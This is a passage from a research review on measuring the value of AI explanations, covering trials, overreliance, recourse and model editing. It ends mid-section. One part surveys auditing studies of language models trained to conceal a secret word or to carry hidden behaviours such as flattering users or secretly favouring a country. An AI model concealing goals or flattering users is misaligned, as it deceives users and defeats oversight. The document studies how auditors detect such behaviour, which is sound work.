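Researchers also need data on how often each signal occurs with each state, since otherwise they can't tell what a good decision would have been.

The score of 0.5 for no biopsy is the same for ill and healthy patients, because without the biopsy nobody finds out who was ill. This is crude, since missing a disease is worse than leaving a healthy person alone, but the method works with other scores. If people can't agree on the scores, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value of the information under a family of scoring rules and reporting the lowest result.

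Participants need to know the scoring as well. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella after seeing a weather forecast. Suppose a person loses three points for getting soaked and one for carrying an umbrella on a dry day. If the chance of rain is 40%, they lose 1.2 points on average by leaving the umbrella at home and 0.6 by taking it. Taking it is the right decision, even if the day turns out dry. But a researcher who only counts how often the choice matched the weather would want people to leave the umbrella at home, because rain is less likely than not, and participants who considered the penalties would look irrational.

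This problem is common. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision.

### The best possible score

Guo and colleagues use an ideal agent as their benchmark. It knows how often each signal occurs with each state, updates its beliefs perfectly and always picks the action with the highest expected score. No real doctor does this perfectly, but the agent's expected score is the highest that anyone with the same information could achieve.

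If the ideal agent knows only that 40% of patients are ill, it has to make the same choice for all of them. A biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 on average, and a biopsy for nobody scores 0.5, so the best score without information about individual patients is 0.5. If the agent knows exactly who is ill, it performs a biopsy only on those patients, which scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Information about individual patients can therefore add at most 0.2.

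Most information is imperfect, and then the ceiling is lower. The general formula is:

R(V) = Σ P(v) · max over a of [ Σ P(s | v) · u(a, s) ]

V is the kind of information available and v is one signal, such as a suspicious radiograph. The action is a, the state is s and the utility is u. For each signal, the agent works out how likely each state is given that signal and chooses the best action. The outer sum averages the resulting scores over all signals.

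Suppose a radiograph looks suspicious in 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. If 40 of 100 patients are ill, 36 of them will have suspicious radiographs, and so will 12 of the 60 healthy patients. Three quarters of these 48 patients are ill, so a biopsy is the better choice for them. Only 4 of the other 52 are ill, so the agent doesn't order a biopsy for them. The average score is (36 × 1 + 12 × 0 + 52 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.62. A doctor who has only the radiograph can't do better than this in the long run, with or without an explanation.

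### Three values of an explanation

The theoretic value is the ceiling minus the best score without information. It is 0.2 if the patient's data settle the question and 0.12 if the doctor has only the imperfect radiograph. If this value is tiny, the task is poorly suited to testing explanations, because even perfect use of the data would hardly change the score.

Guo and colleagues also arrived at about 0.12, using real hospital records and the same score of 0.5 for no biopsy. The calculation is harder with real images because no two radiographs are identical. An ideal agent that treats each one as a separate signal would seem to diagnose every patient in the dataset perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking that the agent does about as well on cases it hasn't seen.

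The human-complementary value is the part of this potential that people's decisions don't already capture. To find it, researchers record what doctors decide without the explanation, then calculate the score of an ideal agent that sees only those decisions and subtract it from the ceiling. Suppose doctors perform biopsies on 70% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and score 0.55. An ideal agent that saw only their decisions could do no better than follow them, so it would also score 0.55. If the data are enough to determine who is ill, the ceiling is 0.7 and the human-complementary value is 0.7 − 0.55 = 0.15.

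This value depends on who is deciding. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about AI advice in general, which can be worth a lot to a novice and almost nothing to an expert who already knows what it contains. The value can also help in designing explanations. In an experiment from *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people's errors fell more when a standard feature attribution came with a second one that highlighted information their own decisions had missed.

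But the measure concerns the information in people's decisions, not how good the decisions are. A doctor who performed a biopsy on every healthy patient and never on an ill one would score 0.2, the worst possible result, but an ideal agent could reverse every decision and score 0.7. The human-complementary value would be zero, even though the doctor badly needs help.

The behavioural value is the average score people actually achieve with the explanation minus the average score they achieve without it. Researchers should assign the explanation at random, since doctors who ask for explanations may differ from those who don't. Suppose that with the explanation, doctors perform biopsies on 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones. Their average score rises from 0.55 to 0.60, so the behavioural value is 0.05.

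Whether that is a good result depends on the ceiling:

| | Data settle the question | Imperfect radiograph only |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible score | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Theoretic value | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Human-complementary value | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Behavioural value | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Behavioural as a share of theoretic value | 25% | 42% |

With perfect data, the doctors have gained a quarter of the possible 0.2 and could still gain another 0.15. The imperfect radiograph lowers the best possible score, so they are already close to it, and a better explanation could add only another 0.02.

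The behavioural value can be negative if the explanation misleads people. It can also be larger than the theoretic value if people start out below 0.5. Doctors who go from 0.40 to 0.65, for example, gain 0.25, which is more than perfect information is worth to an ideal agent. They could have made some of that gain without any explanation if someone had told them that most patients are healthy and that a biopsy is a bad choice unless something points to disease. Guo and colleagues see such a result as a sign that the task is badly designed.

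Their hospital example does not include a behavioural value. They infer the disease, heart dysfunction, from two blood tests, and they use a set of rules to turn radiologists' written reports into decisions about a biopsy. The example shows how to do the calculation, but it is weak evidence about what doctors know. They have also applied the framework to data from earlier user studies, where participants made the decisions themselves.

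### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

In the biopsy case, the theoretic value is the same whether the doctor gets a heatmap, a list of similar patients or a page of random numbers. This follows from Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1, that an explanation computed from a model's input and output can't improve the ideal agent's expected score if the agent already has both.

To prove this, suppose the agent has the patient's data and the model's risk score, and is then given a heatmap. A fixed procedure produces the heatmap from the data and the risk score, so the agent could work out the heatmap itself. Any strategy that uses the heatmap is therefore available without it. The heatmap also can't lower the agent's best achievable score, because the agent can ignore it. So the agent's best achievable score is the same with and without the heatmap.

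This is a case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't add information to it. The same reasoning applies to the model's prediction. If the ideal agent already has everything that went into the model, it learns nothing new about the disease from the risk score.

Real doctors sometimes gain from explanations because they can't do all this processing in their heads. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. In the usual mathematical sense, the message contains a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, but a reader with limited computing power can't use it until someone deciphers it. Deciphering the message "creates" usable information without adding any information in the mathematical sense.

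Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which explanations can help imperfect decision-makers. Some people miss information in the data. A doctor may overlook a faint shadow on a radiograph, and a heatmap that highlights it saves the effort of searching. Others have the right beliefs but choose inconsistently. An explanation can help them judge when to rely on the model, for example if they check whether they would have considered the highlighted features important themselves.

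A third kind of person does not know how the data or the model's predictions relate to the disease. An explanation can help them only if it gives direct information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

Researchers can still compare explanations before anyone uses them. Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal agent would do if it saw only the explanation and not the patient's data. In the hospital example, showing a similar patient was worth more by this measure than two common kinds of feature attribution, but every explanation was worth far less than the full data. They warn that the ranking may not match how much the explanations help people. For example, a heatmap without its radiograph gives little information about the patient, but with the radiograph it may lead a doctor to look in the right place.

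### When the uncertain fact is about the model

In the biopsy case, the model is fixed and the doctor is unsure about the patient. The proof is incomplete when someone is instead unsure about the model itself, such as an auditor who doesn't know whether its developers trained it on toxic text.

An auditor has to say which of two equally likely language models is running, one of which learned from toxic comments. Both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so an ideal agent that sees only the question and answer can do no better than guess. If the auditor also gets a list of the features active inside the model, and only the toxic model has an active feature for insults, the auditor can tell the two apart. The agent couldn't have worked out this list from the question and answer, because it also depends on the model's weights, which the auditor is unsure about.

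The proposition fails when the explanation depends on weights that vary with the fact in question and that the ideal agent can't see. A heatmap in the biopsy case may also depend on the weights, but this isn't a problem because they are the same for every patient and so carry no information about the disease. One repair is to give the agent the weights too, so that it can again compute the explanation itself. But the ceiling is then the score of an agent that can read billions of parameters, and that score may be close to perfect on almost any question about the model.

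In the plain-language version of the argument, Hullman doesn't make this distinction, first writing that an explanation can at most help people extract what is implicit in the model's inputs and outputs, and then describing the limit as the information in the model. These two limits are the same for questions about patients but differ for questions about the model.

The gap matters for one of Guo and colleagues' demonstrations. They trained one model on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments, and had a language model play an auditor who had to tell them apart. The auditor saw a text, the model's continuation and, in some runs, descriptions of up to five sparse autoencoder features. With one feature its accuracy didn't change, and with five it rose by 4 percentage points. An ideal agent that saw three features and nothing else came very close to the ceiling, so the text added almost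 nothing to the features.

If the features come from inside the model under audit, they may well reveal something that the text doesn't, but the calculation can't show this. To estimate the ceiling, Guo and colleagues first sort the cases by explanation and output, then group similar texts within each set. The groups therefore already contain whatever the explanations revealed, so the ceiling can't be lower than the score for the explanations alone.

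Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They used 20 versions of each of four language models, with each version having learned to conceal a different secret word. They ran the same text through a version and the original model, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had a natural-language autoencoder describe the difference. The descriptions named the secret word for most versions.

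The most informative positions in the text came before the user's prompt. A language model processes text in order, so the prompt could not have affected the activations there, and the model had not yet produced any output. The input up to that point was the same for all 20 versions, so the information must have come from the weights. An ideal agent without access to the weights would have had to guess, with a 1 in 20 chance of being right if all the words were equally likely. The autoencoder mentioned "book", and to some extent "song", for every version, but the other secret words appeared mostly for the versions they belonged to, so it was not just naming popular words.

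Auditors can usually ask a model more than one question, though, and with enough questions an ideal agent might learn the secret from the answers. But examining a model's internals worked better than questioning it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025), where an AI agent had to work out what 33 models had learned in extra training on a narrow topic. Given information about activation differences, the agent got the broad topic right for 91% of the models with five questions and 82% with none. An agent without that information got 39% right with 50 questions. These models may be unusually easy to read, however. Broader training, of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data removed most of the effect.

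An explanation that draws on a model's internals doesn't necessarily add information beyond what the text provides. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested methods that use a model's activations to answer questions about a text, such as what currency is used in a country it mentions. For one model, the better method was right 64% of the time, the same as the model itself when it read the text and the question. For another, the method was right 61% of the time, compared with 68% for reading the text. Proposition 1 suggests there would be no advantage, because these questions are about the world rather than the model. In another test, the model that described the activations knew things that the model under study didn't, and the descriptions often reflected the describing model's own knowledge.

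A tool can reveal something new and still have no behavioural value. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and had an AI agent investigate them. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that does not look at the model's internals and instead has a second model write many varied openings for the model under study to continue. Tools that read or alter internals helped with some models, but one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

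Some tools produced accurate clues when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately, but didn't help the agent find the behaviour. In some cases the agent hardly used the tool, and in others it couldn't tell the clues from the noise. Sometimes it had the right evidence but still failed to form the right hypothesis.

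## Trials of explanations in human decisions

Researchers usually run a randomised trial to measure how much an explanation helps people make decisions. Participants judge a series of cases, such as hotel reviews that may be fake, and see a model's verdict on each. A random half also see an explanation of the verdict. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a clear difference between their scores is evidence of the explanation's effect.

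Some researchers compare people who have the model and its explanations with people who have neither. In an experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists tried to spot patients at risk of low blood oxygen during surgery, and they did better with the system. But nobody saw the model's predictions without the explanations, so the experiment provides no evidence that the explanations helped, as Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022).

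### Random heatmaps

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two older trials. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. A gain of 0.10 means that people with the explanation correctly judged ten more reviews in every hundred than people without it.

| Task | Explanation | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
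|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap of influential words | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Deceptive reviews | Similar reviews as examples | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap of random words | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0.00 to 0.01 | All include zero |
| Sentiment, beers | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | At or just below zero |

Surprisingly, people did better even when shown random heatmaps, which highlighted words unrelated to the model's verdict.

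One possible reason is that almost any explanation makes people more willing to follow the model. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 reviews, and people follow its verdict 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. They get 56 reviews right by following correct verdicts and 6 by rejecting incorrect ones, which makes 62. If some highlighting persuades them to follow the model 80% of the time, they get 64 + 4 = 68. Their accuracy has risen by 6 points, although they have learned nothing about the reviews or the model. When there are two possible answers and agreement rises equally for right and wrong verdicts,

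change in accuracy = rise in agreement × (2p − 1)

where p is the share of cases the model gets right. The same rise in agreement is worth nothing if the model is right half the time, and it does harm if the model is right less often than that.

The figures don't show whether this happened, since highlighting might also make people read more attentively. The random heatmaps work like a placebo in a drug trial. Without them, a researcher would probably have attributed all 10 points to the words the real heatmap picked out. The comparison shows that only the remaining 3 points could be due to the choice of words, and even that difference may be chance. A random heatmap is not faithful to the model, so a gain in accuracy alone isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful.

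Guo and colleagues calculated that nearly all of the explanations in the sentiment trial added almost nothing to the information already in people's decisions. In the deception trial, however, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of what an ideal agent could gain from the reviews. A small pilot without explanations would have revealed this difference before the full trials.

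### Averages over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They drew 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. An effect size is a single comparison, so an experiment with several conditions contributes several of them. Guo and colleagues incorrectly describe the meta-analysis as covering 370 studies.

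Vaccaro and colleagues express each comparison as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to put less emphasis on explanations.

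That advice goes a little further than the evidence. The analysis compares experiments that included explanations with others that didn't, and the two groups may also have differed in their tasks, models and participants. Explanations could help in some settings and do harm in others, and Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect such interactions.

It did matter whether the people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments with the same interface, people alone classified 81% of bird images correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. For fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, explanations have the most difficulty helping people on the tasks where they need the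 most help.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers generative AI and uses AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. By October 2026 it contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

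Explanations may have improved now that language models write them, or the AI systems that gave explanations may have been better at the tasks. The comparison is still between experiments, and a gain over people who had no AI includes the benefit of the AI's advice as well as any benefit from the explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat this result as a hypothesis for controlled experiments.

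### Three fraud analysts

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested explanations under conditions close to ordinary work. An online retailer uses a model to score purchases for fraud. The system approves or rejects the clear cases, and human analysts review the uncertain ones. Three of these analysts took part in the test, and they could approve each purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

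The explanations came from three common feature-attribution methods, LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, and listed the six most influential features. The study also included two placebos, one that listed random features and one that listed irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions.

The main score was the share of possible revenue that the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. Approving a fraudulent purchase counted as a loss of three times its value, because fraud can bring penalties and attract more fraud. Blocking an honest customer counted as a loss of 0.8 times the purchase's value, since the customer might pay another way and would probably come back.

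| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 s |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 s |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 s |

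The model's score made the analysts faster. Adding real explanations slowed them down again without significantly changing the revenue lost, and placebo explanations did about as well as real ones. The analysts still felt more confident with explanations. They were fully confident in 36% of decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the largest loss. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. If all purchases had the same value, that analyst would have lost about 13% of the revenue, more than any loss in the table.

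Jesus and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion with the same analysts in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Seeing the model's score made the analysts less accurate, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half of the purchases were fraudulent, performance was measured by plain accuracy, and the analysts could not pass difficult cases on. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions and the sample sizes at once, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

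The newer study has weaknesses too. It had only three analysts, so the researchers could randomise purchases but not people. Everyone saw the data first, then the scores, then the explanations, so the effects of the explanations can't be separated from those of practice. TreeSHAP was the first explanation shown and the placebos were the last, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that by then the analysts had become better at ignoring them. The study is good evidence against a large benefit for these analysts, but it can't exclude a small one.

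*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes a related experiment on matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers, in which participants stood in for conference organisers. Participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods made significantly worse decisions, although most of them believed the highlights were useful. Highlighting similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile did help, but those highlights gave information about the documents and did not explain the model.

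### Explanations from language models

In one recent trial, explanations in fluent language did better than lists of features. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave students either visual pattern puzzles or logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Each participant answered ten hard questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

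They measured two kinds of success, agreement and recovery. Agreement is how often people chose the AI's answer when it was right. Recovery is how often people rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong and found the correct one.

| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreement | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Explanation from a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
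| Puzzles | Probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT | Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Explanation from a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, people without AI were right 24.6% of the time. All four kinds of AI support raised this above 50%, with no significant difference between them, so most of the gain came from the AI's answer. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

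The first version of the paper, from April 2026, claimed that the kinds of support differed significantly in how well people recovered from the AI's errors on the puzzles. That comparison included an artificial policy, which accepted the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The policy reused answers from people who had seen the probabilities, so it was not a separate group. In the August revision, Cohen and colleagues left the policy out of the test, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.055). Probabilities may still help people catch errors more than explanations do, but groups of 20 are too small to show it.

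The LSAT result still held after the revision. People who saw the language model's explanations did much better than people who saw only the answer, and were the only group to beat the AI's 60%. They also recovered from more of the AI's errors, so greater willingness to follow it can't explain the result. One reason may be that people can check a verbal argument against the wording of a logic question, while they first have to translate an explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes.

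The two tasks, however, used different models and explanations, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the task. Each LSAT group again had only 20 people. The paper also gives identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in recovery, probably because of a copying error.

A larger trial found an effect by training a model specifically to help people decide. In Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, participants read short social media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written them. They saw no verdict from the model, only a list of things to look for, such as informal emotional language. The method had three main steps:

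1. Shu and colleagues collected about 21,000 decisions from volunteers who had seen such hints.
2. They trained a simulator to predict what people would decide after reading a given post and its hints.
3. They trained a language model to write hints that, according to the simulator, would lead people to the correct answer.

In the final trial, 1,277 new participants were right 50.2% of the time without hints, which is no better than guessing. Hints from five other methods, including one that trained the model on which hints people preferred, raised this to between 51.2% and 55.2%. The new hints raised it to 63.8%. The gain was similar in a second trial, in which people guessed the party of American politicians from their speeches.

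It is less clear that the hints taught people anything. With the new method, 81.4% of the hints for AI-written posts pointed to typical signs of AI writing, compared with fewer than 40% with the other methods. The hints may therefore have worked mainly by revealing a verdict. No group saw only the model's verdict, although this was the obvious comparison. Language models are good at this task, so simply telling people the answer might have helped more. The hints also describe the post and do not necessarily reflect how the model judged it.

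### Following wrong advice

An explanation can make people follow a model more often without making them better at judging when the model is right. This is a form of overreliance, which means accepting advice one should have rejected.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial, one whose hypotheses were published in advance. In it, 320 people predicted whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations made no significant difference to people's accuracy, but neutral explanations made people follow the prediction significantly more often than when they saw it alone.

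GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so by the earlier formula a 10-point rise in agreement should have raised accuracy by about 4 points, which a trial of this size could easily miss. But an exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy did not rise even that much, because in some conditions agreement rose at least as much for wrong predictions as for right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement any further, and people took longer to decide with them.

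Doctors seem to have a similar problem with citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. Because no group saw the AI's answer without the sources, the study can't show how much the sources contributed.

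The physicians also rated whether each source supported the AI's answer. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought a source supported the AI, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did. These numbers are small. The physicians also rated the sources themselves, and someone who already finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more generously, so persuasion might partly explain the ratings.

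Explanations can also take attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users generally welcomed explanations of the AI's suggestions, but the explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions they accepted. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about.

Trials can reveal overreliance if researchers report agreement separately for right and wrong advice, as Cohen and colleagues did. Including a placebo explanation also helps. But neither method removes the tendency to overrely, which would also exist outside the trial. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was more worthwhile, or when the interface made them think first. People gave lower ratings to the interfaces that made them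 think, so a designer who goes by user satisfaction would probably remove them.

### What better design can fix

Some faults are easy to avoid. A pilot can show that a task leaves too little room for improvement, and researchers can decide the scoring in advance, explain it to participants and pay them accordingly. Cohen and colleagues paid students for every correct answer, while Marusich and colleagues paid everyone $5 regardless of performance. Amarasinghe and colleagues set the costs of errors only after their experiment, in consultation with the analysts. The analysts knew that speed and correctness mattered, but could not have known that the researchers would treat a missed fraud as almost four times as costly as a blocked honest purchase of the same value.

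Unrepresentative tasks are harder to avoid, because researchers need enough errors to see how people respond to them. Cohen and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the AI got wrong 40% of the time. In the puzzle trial, people with probabilities scored 60.5% and people with explanations 57.0%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had otherwise behaved in the same way, the scores would have been:

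- with probabilities, 0.9 × 75.8 + 0.1 × 37.5 = 72.0%
- with explanations, 0.9 × 84.2 + 0.1 × 16.2 = 77.4%

The order reverses because recovering from errors matters less when there are fewer of them. The groups are too small for either difference to be reliable, but the calculation shows why a single average can mislead. Researchers can use the mix of cases that people meet in practice, as in the newer fraud study, or report agreement and recovery separately so that others can do this calculation for their own setting. People may still behave differently once they notice that a model is usually right.

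Experts are scarce, even for well-designed trials. Chen and Talwalkar report that the fraud analysts had to take time from their regular work to participate. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomised 101 American radiologists, many more than related studies, but each diagnosed only 20 cases. Researchers can use simulated participants to pick out promising explanations, then test only those with experts. In both the simulations and the human trial of the fraud task, the explanations didn't help.

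But a simulation can be badly wrong about people. When Shu and colleagues had a language model play the participant, it identified 76.4% of the posts correctly with the original hints, while people managed 51.3% with such hints. The model could probably recognise AI writing without the hints. In the trial, hints trained on the model's decisions worked much less well than hints trained on people's decisions.

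Most trials are also short. Participants in the LSAT experiment answered ten questions, and most of those in the trial by Marusich and colleagues finished within 20 minutes. Over months, people might learn which explanations to trust, or stop reading them, as the fraud analysts seem to have begun to do. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to measure such effects. But the model may be out of date before a longer trial ends. Newer models had already appeared by the time Marusich and colleagues finished collecting their data. They compared the newer models' explanations with the ones they had used and expect people to respond to them similarly, but they haven't tested this.

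## Acting on the model or on one's own circumstances

In the decision-support trials, participants judged cases for which the researchers already knew the right answers. But many people want an explanation so they can change something. A refused applicant wants to change their own circumstances, and a developer wants to change the model. Whether the explanation worked then depends on what happens after they act, which can be slow or difficult to measure.

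### Advice on getting a different decision

Algorithmic recourse is help with reversing an unfavourable decision. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes an explanation of why a lender refused a loan from a recommendation on how the applicant can get one in future.

A counterfactual explanation, such as "You would have got the loan with $500 more income a month", seems to give both a reason and something to aim for. But it describes changing one entry on a form while all the others stay the same, and people can rarely change one part of their lives without affecting others.

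Suppose a lender gives two points for every $1,000 of monthly income and one point for every year in the current job, and approves anyone with 12 points. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month after three years in a job has 11 points. The counterfactual that they would be approved with another $500 a month is correct, because it would add the missing point. So the applicant moves to a job that pays $4,500, but their years in the job go back to zero and their score falls to 9. They would have needed $6,000 a month to get the loan straight after changing jobs.

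The explanation was faithful to the formula, and the applicant understood it, but they did not account for the connection between income and time in a job. That connection is a fact about working life and is not in the model. This is why the survey takes a causal view of recommendations.

### Approval without improvement

Following advice can also change the model's decision without improving the person's circumstances, which researchers call gaming. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the underlying situation changes too. Paying off a debt probably makes a borrower more likely both to get a loan and to repay it. Waiting six months for old credit inquiries to expire gets the borrower past the network that counts inquiries, but may do nothing for their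 ability to repay.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) objects that existing methods typically aim only to change the prediction. A loan applicant might be happy just to be accepted, but the lender would not be, and the applicant may also regret the loan if they can't keep up the payments.

Gaming can also make the advice stop working. Suppose 900 applicants have few inquiries and 10% of them would default, while 100 have many inquiries and 30% of them would default. The network approves only the 900. After the lender starts explaining its rule, the other 100 wait six months and get their loans. If waiting hasn't changed their finances, the default rate rises from 10% to 12%. The number of inquiries no longer distinguishes the risky borrowers, so when the lender retrains the network on the new data, it will probably rely on something else. Anyone still following the old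 advice may then be refused.

In this case, the advice itself led the lender to replace its model. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) aims to prevent this by recommending only actions that improve the outcome as well as the prediction. An auditor, who wants to know how the model works, would still learn that the network counts inquiries. The applicant would get advice on actions that make repayment more likely, even if that leaves out part of the model's rule.

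König and colleagues would also change the decision system, using causal knowledge to build one that predicts accurately both before and after people follow the advice. Applicants who really improve can then expect to be accepted. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* also designs the model and the advice together, and reports better predictions and weaker incentives for gaming.

König and colleagues' guarantee assumes correct causal knowledge, which is hard to get. A lender's records show who repaid but not who would have repaid after changing jobs, and they contain no repayments from people the lender refused. A direct test would be to give advice to a random half of refused applicants, wait for them to act and reapply, and then wait years to see who repays, by which time the lender may well have a different model.

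### Editing a stored fact

A developer who changes a model can check its new outputs within minutes. Suppose a language model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", and the developer wants a different answer. An apparently sensible approach is to find where the model stores the fact and edit it there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall.

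They located each fact with a method called causal tracing:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its activations at every layer. In the Space Needle example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in the recorded activations at a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

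They then edited the facts with ROME, a method that changes one set of weights in a chosen layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If tracing is a good guide, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing finds there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

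This comparison had little room to find a relationship, because ROME's average success was above 96% of the maximum at every tested layer except the last. But the pattern also held for other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, where knowing its location should help. In all of these, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The pattern also held for two measures of whether an edit has the right scope. An edit that moves Paris to another country should still work when someone rephrases the question, but it shouldn't change which country the model places Marseille in.

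Hase and colleagues think tracing does show where information about a fact passes through the model, but that this need not be the best place to override it. Information builds up from layer to layer, so a strong edit in one layer may outweigh what the other layers contribute.

ROME's designers chose layer 6 based on average tracing results, and editing there works very well. Anyone who tried it would have taken the success as support for the explanation. They would have had to try the other layers to learn that most of those work too.

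### Edits in random places

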